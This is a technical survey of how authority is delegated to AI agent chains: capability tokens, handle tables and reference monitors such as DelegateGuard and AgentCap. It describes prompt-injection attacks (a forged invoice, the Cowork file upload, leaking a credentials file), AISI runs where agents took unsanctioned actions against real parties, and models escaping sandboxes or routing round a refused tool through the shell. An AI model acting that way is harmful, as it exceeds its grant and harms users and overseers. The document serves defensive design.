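If the orchestrator has two similar grants, say for two invoices from the same supplier, `par_hash` stops the payer from presenting a token made for one invoice under the grant for the other. The fresh signature in step 5 is a proof of possession, which shows that the sender has the private key matching the token. It covers only this one call, and the draft recommends accepting it for 30 seconds either side of its timestamp. For payments and other actions that can't be undone, the verifier must also keep a record of the proofs it has accepted, or someone could submit the same payment twice. If several machines accept payments, they need to share that record, even if the checking is otherwise "offline".

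Niyikiza considers the comparison rules the novel part and is still having them formally verified. An automated search found no counterexample among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. That is good evidence that the rules are correct, though a particular verifier could still implement them wrongly.

Neil Madden, who has worked on using macaroons with OAuth, asked on the working group's mailing list why the draft didn't use them, and noted that the parent tokens remain valid. With macaroons, the payer never receives the orchestrator's signature, so it can't use the orchestrator's wider grant. Under the draft, the payer receives the orchestrator's whole token as part of the chain. Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that verifiers at other companies shouldn't need a shared secret, and that the payer can't use the parent token without the orchestrator's private key. That answers Madden's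 objection about parent tokens if each agent's key is kept separate. If the same software keeps every agent's key in one file, a compromised payer that can read the file gets the orchestrator's authority too.

### What narrowing leaves open

A misled agent can follow the rules and still narrow a token in a harmful way. If the bank's original token allowed payments of up to 500 euros to any account, the orchestrator could give the payer a token for 500 euros to the attacker's account alone. That token would pass every signature check and comparison. The chain prevents this only if the first token restricts payment to the supplier.

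A token that covers several resources also carries some risk of a confused deputy. Bucci and colleagues recommend that an agent with such a token first delegate to itself access to only the resource it means to use, then send only that narrower token. The agent may still choose the wrong resource, but the tool can't then use the token to access the others by mistake.

Limits on delegation can backfire. Bucci and colleagues call a ban on re-delegation an "anti-pattern" because an agent can get around it by sharing its secret or relaying requests for another agent. Both hide who did what, and sharing a secret may also expose other permissions. Niyikiza keeps a maximum depth but warns that setting it too low encourages people to reuse broad tokens. So the payer's `del_max_depth` of 1 makes sense only if the payer has no good reason to start a helper. The limit can't stop the payer from making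 payments on another agent's instructions.

### Recording a chain and narrowing it

Some proposals mainly record who delegated to whom. OAuth token exchange can list the earlier parties in a nested field called `act`, but Niyikiza notes that this list is only informational when a service decides whether to allow a request. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses `act` to name the agent that performs an action and `sub` to name the party it acts for. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable chain of delegation events that auditors can follow from end to end. It also aims to stop privileges from growing along the chain.

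A record alone doesn't limit anything. If the orchestrator gave the payer control of the whole bank account, the bank would still make the payment, even with a perfect record of that grant. A macaroon does limit what the payer can do, but its chain of hashes doesn't identify who added a particular caveat.

Mara needs both. A record of every hand-over lets each party in a chain hold the next one responsible, even if the first has never heard of the last. But Bucci and colleagues point out that an agent that exists for a few seconds can't be responsible for anything, so the record has to lead to a person or a company. Niyikiza's chain shows which key signed each step, but the people running the system have to record whose key it was.

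### Stolen, leaked and misread tokens

Tokens leak easily in agent systems because they can end up in a model's context, in tool results and in messages between agents. For example, text in an invoice might tell the payer to include its token in its next report. Bucci and colleagues doubt that language models can keep secrets from someone who asks cleverly enough. Anyone who gets a macaroon can use it within its caveats, so the loss is smaller if those caveats fix the payee and set a short expiry time. If using the token requires proof of possession, the thief also needs the private key, which is a good reason to keep the key out of the model's context.

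Alan Karp, the editor of Bucci and colleagues' draft, has proposed giving agents no secrets. An ordinary program would hold the secrets, use them for the agent and block dangerous requests. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another IETF draft, also keeps the underlying OAuth tokens away from agents. These designs make theft much harder, but they don't help if a misled payer asks the program to make a harmful payment that its token allows. The program will sign the request, and the bank will receive a valid proof.

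A service can also misread a restriction, which is a less obvious danger. Macaroon caveats are free text, and each service decides what they mean. An example in the macaroon paper expires on "5/1/13", which is 1 May to an American reader and 5 January to most Europeans. If the orchestrator writes a limit of 43,000 cents and the bank reads it as 43,000 euros, only the bank's original 500-euro limit caps the amount. Fixed constraint types remove some of this ambiguity, but a type like `range` doesn't specify whether a number is in cents or euros. The records used to interpret a value must also be correct. If the token names "supplier 88" and somebody has changed that supplier's account number in the bank's records, the payment goes to the new account.

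Verifiers can also miss a restriction. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the service rejects a macaroon if it can't confirm every caveat, including any it doesn't understand. Under Niyikiza's draft, a verifier likewise refuses a call if it doesn't recognise a constraint type, but it ignores unfamiliar fields elsewhere in the token. If a developer adds a field called `purpose` to limit what the payer may pay for, the token will be correctly signed, but verifiers won't enforce the limit.

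None of these formats can protect Mara from a service that doesn't do the checks. If the bank accepts only her password, she still needs a wrapper like `make_payment`, which would have to check the chain of tokens before using the password.

### Withdrawing a grant across companies

Offline checking makes revocation harder. A company that checks a payment without contacting anyone can't find out that Mara withdrew the grant a minute ago. Niyikiza calls this trade-off inherent, leaves revoking individual tokens out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes. In the draft's example, the first token lasts an hour and the next one half an hour. The recommended upper limit for any token is 90 days, though in practice people should choose a much shorter lifetime.

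Ten minutes is enough time to pay one invoice, but an agent that watches Mara's mailbox for a month needs either a long-lived token, which is dangerous if somebody steals the key, or a steady supply of new ones, which requires the issuer to be online regularly after all.

Revocation is easier if the bank checks its own tokens. It can keep a list of the identifiers of withdrawn tokens and reject any chain that contains one of them. Withdrawing the orchestrator's token would also stop the payer, because the payer's chain includes that token. Bucci and colleagues point out that a service can forget a revoked grant once it has expired, so the list needn't grow forever. A macaroon has only one identifier for the whole chain. The bank can end everything under grant 7731 by deleting its root key, but it can't cut off the payer alone unless someone added a caveat for that purpose beforehand.

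That caveat could require a fresh proof from a revocation service. If each proof lasts one minute and Mara withdraws the payer's access at 14:05, the payer can use its last proof until 14:06 at the latest, even at a company that has never heard of Mara. The tradeoff, much the same as with Miller's dead man's switch, is that no payments go through while the revocation service is down.

*Agent Delegation Chain*, an IETF draft from September 2026, treats its offline checks as a complement to an online server that can revoke access immediately. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* relies on token exchange and can revoke access down the chain in real time. It seems reasonable to choose between offline and online checks based on how much damage a delay in revocation could do. A subagent that reads a public price list can safely keep its access for ten more minutes, but a bank should probably check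 that a grant is still valid before each payment.

### What services require today

Most of this exists only as proposals. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by publishing it. The IETF status page for Niyikiza's draft lists it as an individual submission with no formal standing in the standards process, and the June version expires on 17 December 2026. The draft has one reference implementation, from Tenuo, the company where Niyikiza works. *Agent Delegation Chain* states an intention to converge with Niyikiza's draft, which would spare implementers from choosing between them.

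Macaroons are older and have some real use. The hosting company Fly.io, for instance, maintains its own macaroon library. But Madden's (2024) slides, *Macaroons*, give several reasons to avoid them, including the lack of a standard and many people's dislike of the best-known library. The slides also explain how to use OAuth fields as caveats. Macaroons can be simple and fast but still an awkward choice for two companies whose software must work together.

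For agents' tools, the rules that matter most in practice are probably those of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which Mara connected her mailbox and bank. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, as in the 2025 revision. Servers that agents reach over the web should use OAuth if they support authorization. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings supplied by whoever started the server.

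When a server uses OAuth under these rules, the agent's software must state which server it wants a token for. The server must refuse tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them on. So if Mara's mail server receives a token meant for her bank, it isn't allowed to use that token at the bank. This helps keep services separate, but it doesn't separate the orchestrator from the payer when both use the bank through the same connection. The rules define roles for a client, a server and an authorization server, but not for a subagent.

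MCP's tokens also tend to gain scopes during a task. If a token lacks a scope that the next call needs, the client should normally request a new token with all the scopes it asked for before plus the missing ones. This saves the user from repeated interruptions, but an agent that needed `files:write` once may keep it for the rest of the job. With Niyikiza's tokens, the orchestrator could narrow that access before passing it on, but MCP has no provision for sending a chain of these tokens. MCP puts its token in a request header, and Niyikiza warns that chains of two or more tokens commonly exceed the header sizes that web infrastructure accepts.

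Implementations don't always follow even MCP's existing rules. WorkOS (2026) reports that many still omit the field naming the intended server and the check that a token was issued for that server. The field has been mandatory since June 2025. WorkOS gives no count and has a commercial interest, since it sells login and authorization services, but the claim is plausible because a server that skips the check works normally until it receives a token issued for a different server.

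## Giving a language model references it cannot forge

A signed token is hard to forge, but a language model that can see one can also leak it. An ordinary program can use an object reference without being able to print it. A model handles only text and cannot hold such a reference, so the software that runs its tool calls has to hold it.

### A separate table for each agent

Unix does this with its table of file descriptors for each process. Agent software can likewise keep a table of references for each agent and show the model only their numbers, called handles, with a short description of each. Mara's three agents might have these tables:

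| Handle | Orchestrator | Reader | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write to Mara | Report to the orchestrator | Report to the orchestrator |
| 2 | Start subagents | The invoice | Start subagents |
| 3 | The invoice | (nothing) | Pay the supplier, at most 430 euros |
| 4 | Pay the supplier, at most 500 euros | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| 5 | Pay the supplier, at most 430 euros | (nothing) | (nothing) |

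The orchestrator got entry 5 by asking for a narrower version of entry 4, then passed entry 5 to the payer, where it became entry 3. Two functions do most of the work:

```
function use(agent, handle, values):
    target = table[agent][handle]
    if target is missing: refuse
    reply = target(values)
    for each reference in reply:
        add it to table[agent] and show the model its new handle
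    return reply

function start_subagent(parent, prompt, handles):
    child = new agent with an empty table
    add a reference for reporting to parent
    for each handle in handles:
        if table[parent][handle] is missing: refuse
        add table[parent][handle] to table[child]
    run child with prompt and a list of its handles
```

The software fills in `agent` and `parent` itself, based on which conversation each call came from. If the model supplied them, a misled reader could claim to be the payer. A separate field lists the handles to pass on, so writing "use handle 5" in the prompt transfers nothing.

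Suppose the false invoice contains an instruction for the reader to pay 430 euros using handle 3. The reader's table has no entry 3, so the software rejects the request. If the invoice gives the path of a password file, the reader can't use that either, because no function accepts a path. Handles can be as short and guessable as 3 because an attacker gains nothing from knowing every number in the payer's table.

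The same text is more dangerous if it reaches the payer, whose handle 3 works. The payer could then send the supplier 430 euros that the firm doesn't owe.

Semgrep suggests opaque references, which a server looks up in its own table, as one possible token format. If the server accepts such a reference from anyone who sends it, then anyone who learns the reference can use it, as with a password. Reusing a handle's number is also risky, because the model's conversation may still describe handle 3 as a payment after the software has assigned it to something else.

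The entry must also point to the correct object. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that a task's identifier referred to a wrapper around a running process rather than the process itself, so the agent could report that it had stopped a task while the process kept running.

### Checking at run time or before

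*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working runtime that keeps capabilities outside the model. The paper assumes an attacker may know every tool name, object identifier and file path. Knowing them doesn't help the attacker, because the runtime checks each request against the capabilities of the process that made it.

Zhang also separates the tools a model can see from what it may do with them. An agent that learns a new skill, writes itself a tool or starts a child may see more tools as a result, but it gains no authority over existing resources. When an agent creates an object, the runtime gives it a handle to that object. A parent can pass a child the same grant it holds or a narrower one. The person running the system can also limit authority for the task, and the limit applies even if an agent still holds a broader capability from other work.

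In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded, with no unauthorized effects (0 of 119) and no wrongful refusals (0 of 119). The runtime's designer also designed the tests, so they mainly show that the checks work as intended. The runtime is an ordinary Python program and isn't presented as a sandbox as strong as an operating system's kernel. Any local MCP server it starts runs with the full power of the user's account. *AgentCap* (2026) makes a similar split, with a gateway that checks short-lived signed capabilities before forwarding a call.

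A compiler can do some of this checking before anything runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the model writes short Scala programs and capabilities are variables in those programs. If the model uses a name for which nobody has supplied a variable, the program won't compile. TACIT also bans the language features that could disguise one kind of value as another.

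The compiler records which capabilities each value could use. For example, a program may receive access to a folder during one block of code. If that block returns a function that would read the folder later, the compiler rejects the program because the function still depends on the folder. With a handle table, somebody would have to revoke access to the folder when the block ends.

Odersky and colleagues found that agents could write such code with no significant loss in task performance. TACIT is easy to try because it is open source and connects to existing agents through MCP without changing them. But the compiler checks only the code that an agent sends to it. If the agent still has its ordinary shell, it can do the same work there unchecked.

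### Endo and OCapN

Endo is an open-source project that uses Hardened JavaScript to run JavaScript programs under object-capability rules. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, the developer kriskowal outlines a first AI agent for it. The agent would have its own store of "pet names", the private names a holder gives to its references. It could request further capabilities, save the ones it received, and exchange mail with the user. When the model wrote code, Endo would show the user a request to run it.

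A pet name is a handle made of words. If the payer calls its payment capability `supplier-payment`, the reader gets nothing by writing the same words, because the reader's store has no such entry. To delegate, a parent's code could wrap a capability, as `make_payment` does, and send the wrapper to the child. The language and the rules behind this already work, but kriskowal's document is a plan for the agent and reports no results.

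OCapN (Object-Capability Network) is a protocol for passing references between programs on different machines. Each connection has its own numbered tables of references, so a number copied from one connection means nothing in another. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, serefayar proposes giving each agent its own vat, an isolated unit with private objects and a loop that handles one message at a time. An agent receives its outside capabilities when it starts, and delegates by sending a more limited version of one in a message. The sender gets a promise, a placeholder for a result that will arrive later, so an orchestrator can keep working while the agent making a payment waits for the bank.

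Goblins, a programming library from the Spritely Institute, already provides vats and references of this kind. The agent design is a proposal by one person, serefayar, who acknowledges that the tools are immature and that most engineers would find them hard to learn. The proposal also leaves open how the model inside a vat would refer to its capabilities, but a handle table could connect the two.

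### One ceiling for a whole task

In August 2026, Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, published a broader design by Silverlock. *The Agent Access Model* proposes setting a limit on each task's permissions before any agent starts. A person approves a template for each kind of task. When a task begins, the software keeps only the template permissions that the requester, the agent service and the resource owners also allow. The agent can't raise this limit later, and the model never sees the credentials.

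In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. Trusted software checks and stores the result, then returns an opaque identifier that works only in that task. The posting function accepts only this identifier, and the stored result contains just a status and some totals. So the model can choose when to post but can't write its own message.

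The design also removes permissions during the task, through a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. At first, the agent can contact the processor's support desk. When the confidential report arrives, the software withholds it from the model until every checkpoint has closed the support route. A ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, but by then the agent can't open one. No approval can restore the route during that task.

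This puts a ceiling on the whole chain, including any subagents, which is what Mara wants. But all the work in a run shares that one ceiling, and Silverlock doesn't specify how a reader would get less access than a payer. Mara would still need separate tables below the ceiling, or the reader could make any payment the task allows.

Silverlock presents the model as a reference architecture. Standards exist for narrowing tokens and tying them to a key, but somebody would have to build the ratchet and make all the checkpoints share its state. Silverlock says nobody can yet build the full architecture for an agent that serves several people. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an answer the agent prepared for Alice could leak them to Bob.

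### How ambient authority comes back

All these designs depend on the agent having no way to reach resources except through narrow handles. A general shell is the most obvious way around them, and the handles limit an agent very little if it also has an unrestricted shell. When Li and colleagues had an agent's file tool refuse to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell, because only the file tool made the check and the shell ran with the user's authority.

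A sandbox around the shell helps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code has one that covers shell commands and every process they start, but it is off by default. The built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead, so a user who wants the same limit to apply everywhere has to set it in both the sandbox and the permission rules.

Open network access works like a reference to every address on the network, and a list of approved sites can grant much more access than it appears to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that needed to contact Anthropic's own service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's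 Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

Anthropic concluded that approving an address amounts to granting a capability for everything reachable through it. Its fix lets a request through only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. In effect, Anthropic replaced the name the filter had been checking with a reference to one account.

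*Incident Report* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July. The agents had an open connection, and in 10 of the runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

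No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI therefore doesn't know how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this behaviour an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. Nobody had meant to connect the agents to each other, but one left public messages on the internet for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

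By October, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during each run and resumed most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

Credentials can also give a subagent authority that nobody meant to pass on. Developers often put passwords in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts. A subagent's shell command may therefore receive the orchestrator's bank password even though nobody chose to share it. Files can expose credentials too. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt whose setup steps included sending the contents of a credentials file to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as suspicious.

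Like Karp's proposal, *CapSeal* (2026) keeps secrets in a separate program that uses them on the agent's behalf. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and supplies a limited token for each session.

Agents with separate tables can still influence each other through shared memory. If the reader and the payer use the same notes file, the reader can write instructions that the payer later treats as its own plan. If the memory lasts between sessions, those instructions can take effect each time an agent starts. Li and colleagues also found that all three coding agents, when resuming a saved conversation, accepted a forged entry as a message from the user. The table of handles should therefore be stored where no agent can write, so that no agent can add a line to it.

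A browser already logged in to Mara's accounts has all these problems. The payer can type the bank's address, and the bank will recognise Mara from her cookies. The payer is then using names again, each backed by her full authority. A fresh browser profile with no logins is safer, but it doesn't help if the payment can only be made on the bank's website.

### The routes nobody planned

*AgenticOS (2026)* proposes a strict design in which an agent declares its task in a manifest before it starts and receives only the capabilities the task needs. To be this strict, the design has to prevent the agent from opening network connections directly, running arbitrary programs, or adding to its own capabilities while it runs. Developers can still register new skills.

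That would suit Mara's payer, which only has to make one payment. It would work much less well for an agent looking for the cause of a software fault, because nobody may think of the useful command until several attempts have failed. Even the reader could get stuck if the supplier sends a blurry scan. An agent with more authority might install a text-recognition program, but a reader with one handle to the invoice can only report that the scan is unreadable.

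Agents are also hard to contain because they can find such routes. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths, including paths around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Some Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. AISI attributes its incident partly to agents that kept looking for a way through a difficult problem. A fixed set of references blocks unforeseen routes, whether they would save time or cause an incident.

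Agents can have more freedom where mistakes do little harm. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, it uses a temporary container that has no access to the user's own files and is discarded afterwards. Mara could let the reader try any program on a copy of the invoice, in a container with no credentials or network access, and accept only an amount from it. This works when the agent needs tools, but not when it needs something outside the container, such as a corrected invoice on the supplier's website.

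### Asking for more access

The usual solution is to let an agent ask for authority it lacks. The payer could first ask the orchestrator, which can grant only authority it already holds, so the chain's total authority stays the same. Only requests for authority the chain lacks need to go to Mara. The approval window should show her the actual account and amount from the software's own records, because a misled agent may have written the explanation for the request.

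Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Adding a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because the agent could then work freely inside the user's project folder. Narrow handles lead to more prompts, and in a chain of three agents, all three can send them. Some products now have a model answer routine requests, which saves time but again leaves decisions to a judge that text can mislead.

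The designs differ in what an approval can do. In Zhang's runtime, a user can choose to always allow an action, always refuse it or be asked each time, but approving an action can't replace a missing capability. In Silverlock, which is stricter, an agent that needs more access than its ceiling allows must stop, and somebody has to authorize a new task. This prevents an agent's access from growing with each approval, but the new task starts in a separate environment, and Mara may have to wait while it repeats work.

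To make such interruptions rarer, Silverlock proposes reviewing each template against the record of past runs. If successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing legitimate work to fail, it suggests a wider template for future tasks, and a person decides. The record can mislead, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A firm that pays thirty invoices a month would probably have a decent template within a few weeks. A job run only once has no record, so its missing permissions will turn up one at a time during the work.

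## Checking every delegated action outside the model

An agent's authority may take the form of a handle in a table or a signed token, but it limits the agent only if software checks each call against it. Security engineers call that software a reference monitor if it checks every action and the agent cannot alter or bypass it.

Developers mostly have to supply this check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connect models to tools (in Stripe's case, to payments). All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the particular values in a call. If a paying agent has a refund tool and supplies a well-formed account number, the software runs the call.

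Two systems add the missing check and use capability rules to perform it. *DelegateGuard* (October 2026) mainly controls where an agent may send data. *AgentCap* (November 2026) controls which tool calls may run and checks where their arguments came from.

### A grant with seven parts

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator has a worker format the summary. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive clauses to an outside web address first. In DelegateGuard, whose designers use this example, the worker's capability is an unforgeable identifier for an entry in the monitor's own table. The entry might look like this:

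| Part of the grant | Value for the worker |
|---|---|
| Holder | The formatting worker |
| Purpose | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Labels (the kinds of data it may carry) | Confidential contract clauses |
| Operations | Transform, transmit |
| Sinks | The reply to the user |
| Depth (further levels of delegation) | 0 |
| Revoked | No |

The software that connects agents to a data source, such as a mailbox, attaches the labels. The monitor never reads the text itself. Whenever an agent wants to call a tool, message another agent or write to shared memory, the monitor runs this check:

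```
function authorize(action, capability):
    g = grant of capability
    allow only if all of these hold:
        action.actor is g.holder
        action.purpose is g.purpose or falls under it
        action.operation is in g.operations
        every label in action.labels is in g.labels
        action.sink is in g.sinks
        nobody has revoked capability or any of its ancestors
```

The hidden instruction fails the check on where data may be sent, because the worker's grant doesn't include the web address. The user still receives the summary. Each check takes one or two microseconds.

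A second check applies when an agent creates a grant for a subagent:

```
function delegate(parent, child):
    allow only if all of these hold:
        nobody has revoked parent or any of its ancestors
        parent.depth > 0
        child.purpose is parent.purpose or falls under it
        child.labels, child.operations and child.sinks
            contain nothing that the parent's lack
        child.depth < parent.depth
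```

An orchestrator without access to the web address therefore can't give a worker that access, because the monitor refuses to create the grant.

Revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it. Checking a grant's ancestors matters because agent software often queues jobs, and a worker may start after the user has cancelled the task. The Cambridge CAP computer followed the same chain of ancestors on each memory access.

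Together these rules ensure that every transfer the monitor allows traces back to a user's grant, through a chain in which no child had more authority than its parent. This holds whatever the models do, as long as every transfer goes through the monitor.

However, it doesn't enforce Mara's 500-euro limit. The payer's grant could name the supplier's account as its only sink, but it has no field for an amount, so a wrapper like `make_payment` would still have to enforce the limit behind the monitor. The prototype's grants also have no expiry time, though its designers say one could be added as a further restriction.

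### What the attacks showed

The designers built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction (a tool's output, shared memory or another agent's message) and three goals. The goals were to send data to an outside address, to create a subagent with more authority, and to act after authority had been revoked. Each attack had a harmless counterpart, so a monitor that blocked everything would fail half the test. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions.

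The designers acknowledge that this result is less impressive than it sounds, because each attack asked for something outside the grant and any correct implementation of the rules would have refused it. The same limitation applies to a larger run on 517,401 emails from the Enron archive, which showed that the software can handle a large volume.

Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively, and the monitor blocked every such proposal.

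A longer study tested Qwen2.5-7B agents in 90 runs, half of them under attack. The agents exchanged messages over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All 45 harmless runs finished with the monitor in place. In one email task, the model tried the forbidden transmission again after the first refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

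All nine leaks came from one workflow, in which a worker reviews code with an unpublished vulnerability and posts a comment that outsiders can read. That workflow was attacked nine times, so the monitor failed every time there, though it stopped every leak in the other four workflows. The rate of 0.20 mostly reflects how many of the workflows produced output that outsiders could read, which was one in five.

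The designers then wrote 26 attacks against their own system, most of which stayed within the authority that the agent already had. An agent might declare that secret data had no label, for example, or pass it to another agent through shared memory. They compared five arrangements:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked a secret (of 26) | Harmless tasks blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| A fixed list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
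| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 3 | 0 |
| A filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

On this test, a fixed list of sinks did as well as DelegateGuard's grants. In ten further cases, the fixed list allowed every action and DelegateGuard refused them all. In five of these cases, a worker tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted sink.

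The filter stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five harmless tasks, because those tasks legitimately send confidential data to the user or to an internal record. It also had an unrealistic advantage because it looked for a known marker planted in the secret, whereas a real filter would have to recognise paraphrases of the secret.

### Why a permitted public sink leaks

The three leaks were again in code review, and Proposition 1 in *DelegateGuard* explains why better code wouldn't have prevented them. It applies to any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and ignores what a message says and how long it is. If such a monitor lets an agent write to a sink that outsiders can read, there is a run in which it lets the agent send a secret there. The proof is short:

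1. The grant permits something, so the monitor allows at least one harmless message. Say it is a review comment that a variable needs a clearer name.
2. Replace the text of the comment with details of the vulnerability. Keep the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink.
3. The monitor looks only at the things that stayed the same, so it must give the same answer and allow the comment.
4. Anyone who reads the comment now has the secret.

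Step 2 holds only if the secret can carry the same labels as the harmless comment. This is possible in code review, because the worker needs the vulnerable code to do its job and its grant covers that code's label. It is also possible if the agent can declare a message unlabelled. Under the design, agents cannot remove labels, but in the 26-attack test the monitor accepted whatever labels the agent declared. Reliable labels would therefore protect data that doesn't belong in a public comment, such as a customer's address, but not data that the comment is supposed to be about.

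The sink must also have room for the secret, but a monitor that ignores volume wouldn't notice an agent sending one in small pieces.

When the designers added three more workflows with public sinks, 36 of 84 attacks leaked, but none leaked when they treated every legitimate sink as internal. A designer should therefore first make sinks private where possible. If a sink has to be public, a person or a program must check the content before it goes out, and will sometimes block something harmless.

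### One unnecessary sink

A monitor enforces whatever root grant it receives, including a bad one. To measure how much this matters, the designers left the monitor alone and replayed the 45 attacks and 45 harmless actions under eleven versions of the root grant and its labels:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside sink | 30 | 0 |
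| One extra outside sink, and missing labels | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad; wrong label on the data; no permission to transmit (three versions) | 0 | 45 in each |
| Missing labels; extra labels; a wrong label that the grant also uses; an unused operation; extra depth (five versions) | 0 | 0 |

(The result for an overly broad purpose is odd, since a broader purpose ought to permit more.)

The extra sink let through all 15 attempts to send data out and all 15 attempts to create a more powerful subagent. The latter got through because a subagent that requests the outside address no longer exceeds its parent's authority. Only the 15 attacks that reused a revoked grant still failed. This is the worst case for one extra sink, because the attacker was sending data to exactly the address that somebody had added.

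The harmless actions all worked with the extra sink in place, so nobody would notice the mistake until an attacker exploited it, whereas a missing permission to transmit makes every task fail. Deriving a good root grant from a person's request is a separate problem, but whoever reviews a grant should start with the list of sinks.

### A token for each call

In AgentCap, an agent has no standing permission to use a tool. For each call, the agent's software requests a token from a policy engine and includes the purpose of the call. If the engine approves the request, it issues a signed token, and a separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

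The token specifies the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared intent. It expires after a set time and covers a set number of calls. It also records when the engine issued it, the agent's trust score at that moment, and where to find the decision in the audit log. It lists which other permissions the agent needed first and which ones it may not combine with this one. Under the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance.

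Before issuing a token, the engine requires that:

- it hasn't quarantined the agent;
- the tool is in its catalogue;
- the protected arguments come from acceptable sources;
- the policy permits the declared intent for this tool;
- the agent's trust score is high enough;
- the agent holds any permissions that must come first;
- the new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

The intent check only stops an agent from using a token that was issued for a different purpose. It doesn't stop an agent that has been misled into making a payment, because the model supplies the intent and will still declare that it is paying a bill.

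The check on arguments does more to protect Mara. The policy's author marks certain arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. The author also marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request and chosen fields in the firm's records, and others as untrusted, such as the free text of a document. The engine tracks the values from each source and rejects a sensitive argument if its value appears only in untrusted sources. It therefore blocks the payment if the false account number appears only in the invoice, but accepts the number in the firm's records even if the invoice repeats it.

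The amount is harder to protect than the recipient. Mara asked for an invoice to be paid, and the correct amount appears only in that invoice, so a policy that protects the amount makes the engine refuse the genuine 430 euros. The sample policy protects only the recipient, and because the policy language cannot put a numerical limit on an argument, the engine accepts 4,800 euros as well as 430.

Mellafe Zuvic built a simpler monitor, ScopeGate, that does cap amounts, at a limit a person sets in advance. An early prototype let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because NaN is never greater than any limit. The corrected version accepts only a finite number within the permitted range.

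AgentCap's trust score could also let an attacker stop a firm from paying its bills, even if the attacker can't steal its money. Under the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8, each refusal or suspicious outcome cuts its score by 30%, and the engine quarantines it after three. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single refusal blocks a new agent from making them by lowering its score to 0.56. By the published formula, the agent then needs about 80 normal outcomes to recover.

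### What a child token can narrow

An agent that holds a token can sign a narrower one for another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between agents of those types. The child's token must keep the same action and resource as the parent's. It cannot allow more calls or have a longer lifetime, and its remaining delegation depth must be lower.

When the child makes a call, the gateway starts with the child's token and works back to the first one. At each step it checks the delegating agent's signature, compares the child's limits with those its parent had at the time, and makes sure nobody has revoked the token. Finally, it checks the policy engine's signature on the first token. It repeats all these checks for every call. Checking a chain of three levels takes about 0.15 milliseconds.

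Because delegation can't change the resource, an orchestrator that may read the whole documents folder can't use it to limit the reader to a single invoice. The reader would need its own token for that invoice, and the engine can issue one only if the policy's author has defined a permission that narrow. By contrast, DelegateGuard can narrow the data, operations and destinations at each step, but it has no call limit. Mara would want both the narrower access and a call limit.

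### The cost in finished tasks

The designers tested AgentCap on two standard collections of attacks. AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel agency, an office and a chat service, and has 949 combinations of a user's task with an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 prepared cases. Each arrow below runs from the agent alone to the agent with the monitor:

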